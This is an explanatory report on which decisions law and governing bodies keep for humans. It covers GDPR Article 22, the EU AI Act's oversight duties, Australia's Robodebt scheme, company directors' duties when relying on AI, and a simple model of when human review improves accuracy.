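The committee can also test how much the framing matters by having two panels judge the same old loan files. One panel's papers would start with last year's cash flow and the other's with the three-year average, but both would include both figures. If the panels often reach different decisions, the choice of starting figure is determining the outcome of loans that the committee believes it is deciding itself.

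## Decisions that law and public bodies reserve for people

The law already requires a human role in some decisions. Some rules require a person to make the decision. Others require only that a person can oversee the system, or that people affected by a decision can ask for a human review.

| What the rule requires | Example | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| A person makes the decision | Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal agency decisions likely to have a high or very high impact |
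| A person can oversee the system | Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those for hiring or credit scoring |
| An affected person can ask for human review | Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, when the organisation relies on a contract or the person's explicit consent |

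Of these three, only the Canadian rule reserves a decision for people. It requires that "the final decision must be made by a human" (quoted in Green, 2021, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*), though a decision that a human merely approved would satisfy it.

Article 14 covers how the system works, so it can be satisfied without anyone looking at each case. A right to review helps only people who use it, and the decision may already have harmed them by the time they do. Green points out that many people will not know about the right or have the means to use it.

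### When a decision counts as solely automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) treats the article as a qualified prohibition. On that reading, an organisation needs one of these exceptions to make such a decision, even if nobody objects.

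Article 22 protects people, not companies, so if the bakery in the earlier examples were a European limited company, its $2 million loan would normally fall outside the article. The article might apply if the bank scored the owner personally, for example before accepting a guarantee.

The hardest question is what "solely" means. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on it in 2023 in *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, which involved the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's reading, the applicant could be unable to get an explanation of the score, because the lender could not give one and the agency would not have to.

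SCHUFA had automated only the analysis stage, but the court treated the analysis as the decision because the next stage might add so little to it. A bank therefore cannot rely on the defence that its software never recommends anything.

Article 22 still does not apply to a decision that involves genuine human judgement. According to Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice*, a person at the bank has to reflect and deliberate, not just appear to. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard in 2023 to Uber's dismissal of drivers over suspected fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

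Real review is harder to distinguish from symbolic review when nobody has examined the individual cases. Green found that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decisions are really automated. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, gives the example of VioGén in its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). An external audit of this Spanish system, which assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations 95% of the time.

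That figure, like a long run of approvals, is weak evidence of careless review. The auditor would also need to know whether the police had rejected the right 5%.

The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objected that a European Commission proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change.

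### What the AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act splits responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

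The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer of an AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system helps make certain kinds of decisions about them, including decisions on credit.

Neither article generally requires a person to check every output. The Act is stricter about identifying people from their faces or other physical features:

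- Before a deployer acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, two competent people must separately confirm it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate.
- When police search for a suspect in recorded material, they may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

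The requirement to keep overseers aware of automation bias is weak protection, since experiments have found that people follow wrong advice even after training. The effect of oversight rules will depend largely on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. For a credit-scoring system, a checklist can confirm that there is an override button, but it would take a trial with known errors to show whether loan officers press it at the right time.

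Regulators cannot yet enforce either article. The oversight rules for systems such as credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Take measures to support staff's understanding of AI | Already applies |
| Articles 14 and 26, for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring and credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
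| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance by older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

The AI literacy duty that already applies is also weaker than it was. Organisations originally had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but under the 2026 regulation they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. National authorities received enforcement powers in August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), but countries must set up their authorities before those powers can be used.

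The oversight duties may never apply to older private systems. If a bank starts using a credit-scoring system before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. The bank would still have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR.

Under Article 26, a financial institution meets the Act's general duty to monitor a high-risk system by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. How well banks monitor these systems will therefore depend heavily on those rules and on how financial supervisors enforce them.

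### Court rulings and nuclear weapons

In July 2025, the Administrative Office of the US Courts issued interim guidance that cautions against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases, to AI. Under guidance updated in 2025, judges in England and Wales are personally responsible for anything produced in their name.

These rules allow AI in research and drafting, where errors can still reach a ruling. In the same month as the American guidance, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later explained that staff had used AI while preparing the drafts. No one had left the decisions to AI, but the usual checks had failed. A court that wants to reserve its judgments for people therefore also needs a rule about who checks a draft against the case file and the law.

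Presidents Biden and Xi made a similar commitment about nuclear weapons when they met in Peru in November 2024. According to the White House's written account of the meeting, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use these weapons. The commitment is political, with no inspections or penalties to enforce it.

It also covers only the decision to use the weapons and does not mention the systems that would warn a president of an attack. A president with only minutes to respond could not repeat the analysis behind such a warning, so a human could make the final decision while relying almost entirely on what a machine had detected.

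The next commitment was broader but less firmly recorded. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. But *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reported that China's account called for AI to remain "always under human control".

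That general principle does not specify which military decisions a person must make. "Involved" is also vague. It could describe an officer who studies the evidence before choosing a target or one who approves a list of 50 targets in a minute. The 2024 statement at least identifies a particular decision.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm automated analysis can do when an agency removes the checks on it. It ran from 2016 to 2019 and was meant to recover overpaid welfare. Software compared people's annual income in tax office records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency every fortnight. When the two differed, the system could spread the annual figure evenly over the year and calculate a debt from the average.

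Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and received benefits for the next six months. She correctly reported no income during those months. Averaging her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 in each, including the 13 when she had no work. The agency could then demand repayment of benefits she was entitled to.

The calculation used simple division and did not need AI. Before Robodebt, staff investigated a mismatch, for example by asking an employer for payslips, and then decided whether the person owed anything. The scheme removed most of that work and left recipients to explain the mismatch, often several years later. If they did not reply or could not find old records, the agency could use the average.

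In November 2019, the government conceded in a Federal Court case that it could not lawfully raise a debt in this way. When the court approved a settlement with recipients in 2021, it put the unlawful claims at A$1.76 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and that removing the human element had been a key factor in the harm.

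The EDPS emphasises the remaining staff, who were formally responsible for reviewing debt notices. Many processed the notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The two accounts are compatible, since the agency had removed the investigation that could have exposed a false debt and then gave its staff little reason to ask for one.

Having a person approve each notice would probably not have helped much, because the woman's annual income and the division by 26 were both correct. To catch the error, a reviewer would have needed her payslips, time to read them, and the authority to reject averaging. The royal commission found that government lawyers had warned about averaging in 2014, so officials could also have stopped the scheme before it began.

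### Green's case against oversight rules

Green thinks governments rely far too much on human review. He surveyed 41 policy documents: 23 laws or proposed laws, 8 pieces of guidance, and 10 documents about American tools that score the risk of crime or child neglect. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining "meaningful" precisely.

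He first objects that people largely cannot do what these policies require. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overruled recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of an algorithm's output did not reliably help, and sometimes led people to trust wrong advice.

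The evidence about judges is harder to interpret than the evidence about police. A facial recognition match is either right or wrong, but a judge who overrules the algorithm to detain a defendant may have a good reason that the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness. Harsher treatment of Black defendants with the same score is more troubling, although the scores may not capture every relevant difference between cases.

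Green's second objection is that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. His main example is a 2016 case, *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court acknowledged concerns about errors and bias but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

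Green finds this reasoning circular. A score is useful only if it changes some sentences, so it needs to be good enough for that purpose. The court's reasoning is more defensible if the court was asking only whether this defendant had been harmed, but the reasoning still does not show that judges can correct the score's errors in other cases.

Human oversight can also shift the blame. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but they had not chosen to buy the system.

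Green's evidence is a strong reason for governments not to assume that human review will work, but it is weaker support for a general conclusion about whether it does. His survey shows what policies require, not how each one works in practice, and most of the experiments he cites involve risk scores and other predictions. Human review can work. One evaluation he mentions found that child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and the court reviewers described earlier mostly did better with their AI tool than the tool did alone.

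### Making the agency prove its case

Instead of relying on a person to correct each decision, Green would make the agency justify the system before using it. Some uses would be banned outright, however accurate the software. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
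|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where rigorous research shows a benefit |

An official needs little discretion to calculate a benefit from confirmed payslips, but much more to decide whether illness justifies forgiving a debt. Australia's Robodebt scheme would have failed on trustworthiness even though its calculation looked routine, because an annual income total doesn't show when during the year someone earned the money.

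If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency would have to test the combination as well as the algorithm. Green suggests starting with cheap experiments on members of the public, then testing the officials who would use the algorithm, and monitoring them after launch. The agency would publish its case for the algorithm, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology. City departments must report on a proposed tool and get the city council's approval.

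This process would have given Australian officials a better chance to stop Robodebt than signing each notice would have. But an agency can write a persuasive case for a bad system, and a city council may lack the expertise to challenge it. Experiments are also practical for thousands of benefit claims but much less so for a decision that a government makes once in ten years.

### Conditions for effective oversight

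The EDPS accepts much of Green's criticism, including the danger that human review will legitimise a defective system. It also wants public review before deployment and outright bans on systems that violate fundamental rights. But it spends more time on how to make human review work, beginning with four conditions that it takes from Sterz and colleagues:

- The system gives reviewers a way to intervene and override it.
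- Reviewers have the information they need to evaluate its decisions.
- They have the agency to override it when appropriate.
- They intend to do the job properly, for example by trying to make decisions fair.

Missing even one of these conditions can make the review ineffective. In Poland, job centre advisers were allowed to change an algorithm's classification of unemployed people, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. When the British exams regulator used an algorithm to adjust grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how it was applied. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

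The fourth condition may be the hardest to meet because it depends on the organisation's goals as well as the reviewer's character. The EDPS describes a European Commission study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to be fair than from one that was not. They tended to put the company's interests before fairness. A loan officer with time, information and authority may still approve an unfair refusal because it seems good for the bank.

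The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time, auditing how they use the system, and having a second person check critical decisions. The second person can either review the first reviewer's decision or judge the case separately. An agency that handles large numbers of decisions can check a sample, but it will find many errors only after they have affected people. The EDPS therefore suggests checking more cases where the risk is high or the system is uncertain.

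Airport security already uses planted errors to test screeners. Software adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable times, then shows the screeners whether they caught them. This would be harder to do for welfare decisions, because an agency first has to establish which decisions are wrong, and some depend on judgement.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also try to answer Green's concerns. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that poor oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They divide oversight into at least three layers: people who correct individual outputs, people who look for patterns and change the system, and people who enforce legal and contractual obligations.

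In a scheme like Robodebt, a caseworker in the first layer could ask a woman for her payslips. An analyst in the second could check several hundred debts calculated by averaging against real payslips to find how often the method gave the wrong answer. A lawyer in the third could stop the scheme because the method was illegal. The practical advantage is that the caseworker no longer has to work out from individual notices that the whole method is wrong. Gaube and colleagues offer this as a framework and do not show that it reduces errors.

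## Decisions that company boards cannot hand over

Rules on automated decisions, such as Article 22 of the GDPR, protect the people a decision affects. Company law reserves decisions for people mainly to protect shareholders, who entrust their money to directors and need someone to answer for how it is used. Company law is fairly precise about who must decide, but much vaguer about how much of the thinking they must do themselves.

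### How a board delegates

The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs about two-thirds of the largest American companies, requires a board to manage the business or direct the people who do. Managers can therefore make most decisions, but some stay with the full board because of the law, the company's charter and bylaws, or the board's own list of "matters reserved".

| Source of the limit | Decisions kept for the full board |
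|---|---|
| Delaware law, for companies formed since July 1996 | Changing the bylaws; approving or recommending most matters on which the law requires a shareholder vote, such as selling substantially all the company's assets |
| Delaware law, for older companies that have not adopted the newer rule | Changing the bylaws and most charter amendments; adopting a merger agreement; recommending dissolution or the sale of substantially all assets; dividends and new shares, unless the board has authorised a committee to handle them |
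| The board's own list (typical examples) | Long-term strategy, the annual budget, hiring and firing the chief executive, acquisitions above a set price |

The law requires the full board to make fewer decisions than one might expect. A company that buys another for cash usually doesn't need a vote from its own shareholders, so its board could delegate even a large purchase to a committee of directors. If the full board has to decide, it is usually because the company's own rules require it.

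These limits only determine which people decide, so directors could approve an AI's recommendation without reading it and still comply with all of them. Corporate Board Member's *AI Governance Is A Board-Level Discipline—Not A Technology Decision* urges boards to state, before they approve spending on AI, which judgements must remain human. Otherwise, it argues, management will settle the question bit by bit as it adopts new tools.

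### The duty to be informed

Before making a business decision, directors must inform themselves of "all material information reasonably available to them". Mojica (2026), in *AI In The C-Suite*, takes that standard from *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a 1985 case in which Delaware's Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent. They had approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk from the chief executive and without reading the agreement.

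The business judgment rule strongly protects directors who inform themselves. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, courts will not second-guess a decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and the board acted carefully and in good faith. Courts judge directors' care by what the directors read, how long they had, how critically they read it and whether they took expert advice. Directors need only review the information that matters to the decision, but they may not accept it blindly.

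Directors breach this duty only if they are grossly negligent, and even then a company's charter can exempt them from paying damages if they were loyal to the company. A director who skims an AI summary and votes yes may therefore do the job badly without owing damages, so the legal minimum is a poor test of whether a board led a decision.

Directors must also make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings serious problems to their attention. Mojica imagines a company whose AI flags only 40% of illegal kickbacks. Its board might still escape liability, because directors are liable for a systematic failure of oversight, and having a weak system may not count as one. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) argues that boards relying on AI for monitoring must make a good-faith effort to validate and supervise it. Courts have not yet said how much effort that takes. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate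 AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that, as of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a claim that a board failed to oversee AI risk.

### Relying on officers, experts and AI

No board can check everything, so section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on information from its officers, employees and board committees. The same protection covers reliance on outside advisers if the company chose them with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the matter is within their expertise.

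An AI system is not an officer, an employee, a committee or a person with professional expertise. Mojica writes that every case under this section so far has involved information that humans gathered and produced. Counting a report generated from the company's records as a record would stretch a rule written for documents such as accounts and minutes, though a lawyer might argue for it.

A law firm's article on Mondaq concludes that directors have to rely on the people who use and validate the AI, not on its output. If a chief financial officer builds a forecast with AI, checks it and presents it to the board, the directors are relying on an officer, as the section allows. If the officer never checked it, directors who had no reason to suspect this are probably still protected, but directors who knew would struggle to show good faith. A director who privately asks a chatbot what the target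 company is worth is not relying on anyone the section mentions.

Mojica treats it as an open question whether the section protects directors who rely on experts who rely on AI. Delaware's legislature has not settled the question. Its 2026 changes to company law amended three other sections, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026).

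A director is not automatically liable when section 141(e) offers no protection. A shareholder who sues would still have to overcome the business judgment rule, and a director who used a chatbot to find questions for the chief financial officer would look better informed than one who asked none.

### Australia's stricter test

Australian law requires more of directors who rely on advice. In *Corporate responsibility and directors' duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, Chief Justice Bell of New South Wales (2026) sets out the main sections of the Corporations Act and considers how they would apply to AI.

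| | Delaware | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a director | A natural person | An individual aged 18 or over |
| When directors can rely on an outside expert | They act in good faith and reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence, and the company chose the expert with reasonable care | They act in good faith, reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence, and make an independent assessment of the advice |
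| Protection for business judgement | Courts presume that directors acted properly | Directors generally have to prove that they met the conditions, including a rational belief that the decision was in the company's best interests |

The main difference is the independent assessment. Bell asks how a director could make one when nobody can tell what data an AI used or how it reached its answer. He sees a similar problem with the rational belief, which an Australian court has held must rest on an arguable, though not necessarily convincing, process of reasoning. A director whose only reason is that the AI recommended the deal has no such reasoning, and Bell finds it "extremely doubtful" that such a director could use the defence. He gave this view in a lecture, not a ruling, but he is unusually well placed to predict how a court would rule.

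Australian directors may delegate any of their powers to a person, unless the company's constitution prevents it. They cannot delegate to AI, because it is not a person. Directors remain responsible for what a delegate does unless they had reasonable grounds to think the delegate reliable and competent. Bell does not settle what happens when an employee accepts a task and lets AI do all of it.

In a 2026 judgment about the casino company Star Entertainment, Justice Lee held that directors may rely on management without checking unless they know, or should know, of a reason not to. But they cannot let management's advice replace their own attention to an important matter that is specifically the board's responsibility. According to Ashurst, the court found against the former chief executive and the former general counsel, but the regulator failed to prove any of its case against the non-executive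 directors.

Other countries have similar principles. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgement. For South Africa, Vogel's *AI in the boardroom* cites section 76 of the Companies Act and a 1980 case in which the judge said that a careful director would consider advice but not accept it blindly. Vogel suggests that human experts validate the AI's output before directors reach their own decision. This fits the law well, but it depends on the experts still being able to find the AI's errors.

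### What directors already do with AI

Morrison (2026), in *AI*, reports on a survey of 104 directors of US public companies, 82% of whom had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025. They mostly used it to learn about technical subjects, prepare for meetings, compare their company with others and summarise board papers. More than half said their company had no policy on directors' use of AI. Corporate Board Member ran the survey with Diligent, which sells board software and has an interest in these findings.

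OnBoard (2026), another software vendor, surveyed 531 governance professionals and reported that 92% of directors used AI. *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom*, a survey by the Norwegian business school NHH, found that three in four board members used it, but NHH recruited them partly through LinkedIn, which may have attracted enthusiasts.

Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), a survey with the Society for Corporate Governance, covered 92 public and 14 private companies. The respondents were company secretaries and lawyers, the people who organise board meetings. Of those at public companies who answered the question, 71% were unsure whether their boards had used AI in meeting-related work. Only 8% said directors were expected to check AI output or its sources.

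These results are compatible if many directors use AI on their own. They have good reason to, since board papers have become enormous. AICD's *AI and board reporting* recounts Justice Lee's complaint in the Star case that what used to be a modest bundle now resembles "an electronic publishing project". A director with 600 pages to read before a meeting will be tempted to ask AI for a summary, and the chair may never learn that several directors relied on the same summary when they voted.

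Lloyds Banking Group is taking a more open approach by testing a "board bot" that reviews confidential material, helps directors and executives prepare for meetings and checks for bias in decisions, according to Retail Banker International. The bank knows which tool its directors have, but it has not published results showing whether they ask better questions.

### Should directors have to document how they used AI?

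Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue that AI weakens the reason for protecting directors' business judgement. Courts defer to directors because they assume the directors understood the matter and weighed it. If an opaque system did the weighing, the court has no human judgement to defer to. Board Agenda reports that the two professors would protect only directors who question the AI, insist that its output be traceable and document why they relied on it.

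Records are easy to produce, which weakens this proposal. An AI could draft a page of searching questions and thoughtful answers for every board paper, and a court would have trouble telling it from a record of a real discussion. The rule might also lead directors to hide their use of AI, or to prefer a human adviser whose reasoning is just as obscure because using one requires no special record. Delaware limits directors' liability so that they will take sensible risks. A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems by requiring only that directors be able to explain the main assumptions behind a decision, whether a person or an AI produced them.

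### Could AI make boards less dependent on management?

Directors depend on executives for most of what they know about the company, including how well those executives are doing. Bana and Julka (2026), in *The rise of AI board members*, argue that AI could reduce this dependence. With it, a director could compare this year's forecast with the last five, look for risks that have disappeared from the board papers, and check management's account of the market against public data. Few part-time directors have time to do this by hand.

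Bana and Julka describe an experiment at the Austrian company Giesswein in which AI prompted executives to consider alternatives they might otherwise have missed. The AI helped mainly by interrupting habits of thought, and this depended on people questioning its answers. Executives seem unworried by more scrutiny. In PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026), 99% of executives thought boards should use AI for oversight.

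Whether AI gives directors an independent view depends on its sources. If management chooses the tool and supplies the documents, the summary is still a shorter version of management's account. Directors may also trust AI too much. Bana and Julka cite a study by the software company SAP in which about 74% of executives had more confidence in business advice from AI than from colleagues or friends. The case for AI as an independent view is strongest when the tool can draw on sources outside management's control and directors take what they find back to the people responsible.

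Some scholars suggest that directors may eventually have a duty to use AI. Bell recounts O'Malley's argument that as AI makes more information available, courts will expect boards to have considered that information. Bell thinks a board should ask whether it has enough reliable information, not whether it has consulted everything that exists. But he accepts that directors may increasingly benefit from using AI to test their view when a decision depends on thousands of contracts.

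### A seat for AI

Several organisations have given AI a place in the boardroom. International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi appointed a non-voting AI observer in 2024, and Bana and Julka report that Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave an AI a voting seat in 2025. The earliest case is Vital, a program at the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures. Bana and Julka write that Vital had votes on investments from 2014, while Bell describes it as an observer without a vote. The firm's managing director said the board had agreed not to make an investment that Vital did not support, which amounts to a veto whether or not Vital formally had a vote.

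The best argument for giving an AI a board seat is that it can read every paper and has no friendship with the chief executive to protect. The head of Board Intelligence, which built the Lloyds tool, imagines an AI warning directors during a meeting that they are falling into a trap. Bell worries that this would stifle or steer the discussion. It could equally start one, if the directors discuss the AI's objection instead of accepting it as final.

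Giving an AI adviser a vote on the board adds little to its advice. On a board of eight people and one AI, the AI's vote changes the result only when the people split four to four. Those are the decisions where shareholders most need someone to answer for the choice, and nobody can sue an AI or disgrace it by removing it. Whoever configures the AI could also influence its vote. Delaware and Australian law both rule out AI directors in any case. An AI adviser without a vote can raise the same objections, provided the board does not promise to obey it.

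### An acquisition paper prepared with AI

Suppose a food manufacturer incorporated in Delaware wants to buy a rival for $120 million, and its board has reserved for itself the decision on any acquisition above $50 million. Management used AI to read the seller's documents and draft the board paper. The paper forecasts that the rival will generate $10 million in cash a year and that the merger will save another $4 million a year. Its valuation divides each steady yearly amount by 10%, which makes the rival worth $140 million to the buyer.

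The AI took the savings figure from the seller's presentation. It also left out a clause that lets a customer worth $2 million a year leave if the rival changes owners.

| After the purchase | Value | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | $140 million | $20 million gain |
| Only half the savings appear | $120 million | None |
| The customer leaves | $120 million | None |
| Both happen | $100 million | $20 million loss |

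A director who reads only the summary sees a $20 million gain. To decide for themselves, the directors should read the valuation and its assumptions, the main terms of the purchase and the advisers' report on the rival's contracts. They should ask where the savings figure came from, who checked it, which customers can leave and what would make the deal a bad one. It would also help if they formed a first view before seeing the recommendation. Uebler (2010) quotes a description of valuation as a "subjective and uncertain enterprise", so the board will probably want an investment bank's opinion, and should ask whether the bank used the same savings figure.

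Some of this is law in Delaware, and some is only good advice:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The directors themselves vote | Settled law |
| They inform themselves of the material information reasonably available and review it critically | Settled law |
| They may rely in good faith on the finance chief's forecast and on a carefully chosen bank's valuation | Settled law |
| They may rely in the same way on AI analysis that nobody has checked | Unsettled, and doubtful |
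| Management tells the board where it used AI, how it verified the results and whether it considers them reliable | Advice from Bell |
| At least one director reads the largest customer contracts in full | Advice |
| The minutes record the main assumptions, the key points of discussion and the reasons for the decision | Advice, and useful evidence in a lawsuit |

The minutes might record that the directors asked about the savings, learned that the figure came from the seller, and made the offer conditional on the customer agreeing to stay. Such a record is better evidence of judgement than a statement that the board "considered the AI analysis carefully". A full transcript is unnecessary and could do harm. Bell warns that opponents in court may obtain AI recordings of meetings, that the recordings may expose confidential legal advice, and that directors who know this may speak less frankly.

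Private chats with an AI can end up in court as well. In the Delaware Court of Chancery case *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), the game publisher Krafton had bought a studio and might owe its former owners another $250 million if the studio's games sold well. As Bell recounts, Krafton's chief executive wanted to avoid paying. The company's lawyers warned him of the risks, so he turned to ChatGPT, followed most of its recommendations and later deleted the chats. The court found that Krafton had broken the purchase agreement by dismissing key employees without valid cause and seizing control of the studio. It gave the studio's head his job back and extended the period for earning the payment, according to Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*.

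The case was about a contract and did not decide whether the chief executive had breached his duties to Krafton. But the AI's answers became evidence against him, and Sidley warns that executives' conversations with AI may not be confidential in court unless they involve legal advice from a lawyer. If a director asks a chatbot how to justify the $120 million purchase, a judge may well read the question later.

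## How to choose which decisions stay human-led

The law reserves only a few decisions for people, so governing bodies have to choose which others to keep human-led. They usually keep a person in charge for one of two reasons. The first is accuracy, because a person catches errors the machine makes. The second is authority, because the decision involves choosing between values, affects someone's rights, or needs a person who can answer for it.

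A governing body can tell which reason it has for keeping a decision human-led by asking whether it would still want a person to decide even if the AI were never wrong. It probably would not want a person to sort a plant's routine alarms, but many people would want one to decide whether to send someone to prison. *Human Tool* (2026), a framework for AI agents that call on people for help, adds that a person may have information the AI lacks, such as a customer's private preferences. This is a version of the accuracy reason, because it disappears once somebody gives the AI the information.

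### When review makes decisions more accurate

Reviewers correct some of a machine's errors, but they also overturn some of its correct decisions. If the AI errs in share a of cases, and reviewers catch share r of those errors and wrongly overturn share f of the correct decisions, then:

final error rate = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f

The first term is the errors reviewers miss, and the second is the errors they add. Review helps only if r is greater than f(1 − a)/a.

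Imagine a benefits agency whose AI decides 1,000 claims and gets 20 of them wrong, so a is 2%. Reviewers wrongly overturn 1% of the 980 correct decisions, which adds about 10 errors. They therefore have to catch more than 49% of the AI's errors before they do any good. All the numbers are hypothetical:

| | Errors missed | Errors added | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 0 | 2.00% |
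| Reviewers catch 30% | 14 | 9.8 | 2.38% |
| Reviewers catch 60% | 8 | 9.8 | 1.78% |

A catch rate of 30% is realistic for some work: the programmers described earlier fixed only 28% of silent defects at first.

If the AI improves until only 1% of its decisions are wrong, the same reviewers have to catch 99% of its errors to break even. If it improves any further, even reviewers who caught every error would do more harm than good. Accuracy is then no longer a reason to keep the decision human-led, and this can happen quickly. Margondai and colleagues describe a set of graduate-level science questions on which experts scored 65% and the best AI 39% in late 2023. AI overtook the experts within about a year. Exam scores don't show how well an AI would handle an agency's work, so the agency still has to measure the AI on its own cases. Accuracy can also become a reason again, for example when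 the law changes and the AI starts receiving unfamiliar claims.

An agency can filter out mistaken objections by having a second person review only the cases where the first reviewer disagrees with the AI. Suppose the second person confirms 90% of the correct objections and 20% of the mistaken ones. If the first reviewer catches 60% of the AI's errors, the final error rate falls from 1.78% to about 1.12%, and the second person handles only about 22 of the 1,000 claims.

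The formula counts every error equally, which is often wrong. If each AI error does ten times as much harm as each error reviewers add, reviewers need to catch only 4.9% of the AI's errors to prevent as much harm as they cause.

Review also costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) treats review as worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is higher than the error rate after review plus c/L, where c is the cost of a review and L is the loss from an error. With the better reviewers in the table, a $150 review and a $50,000 loss, that sum is 1.78% + 0.30% = 2.08%, just above the AI's 2%, so review is not worth its cost. If the loss is $2 million, the sum is 1.79%, so review is worthwhile. The paper concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every kind of error.

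The catch rate depends on how much time reviewers have. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) compares the hours available with the hours that proper review would take. If an office receives 400 decisions a week and each needs half an hour, proper review takes 200 hours. Three reviewers with 30 hours each can cover only 45% of that work. The paper cites evidence from patent offices that when examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

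### Whether the authority reason can expire

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that some public decisions must stay with people however capable AI becomes. This "non-delegable core" contains decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or need moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance.

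Engin and colleagues conclude that a person has to be present when a decision is made, and that checking it afterwards is not enough. In a democracy, officials answer to ministers, ministers to parliament and parliament to voters, so there is always someone to punish, remove or overrule. Engineers can log and inspect an AI's output, but the AI cannot bear responsibility for it, and adding a second AI to check the first only makes the chain longer. Engin and colleagues leave open whether people decide better than machines. They accept that a well-designed system may be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to challenge, but say this does not settle who answers for its decisions.

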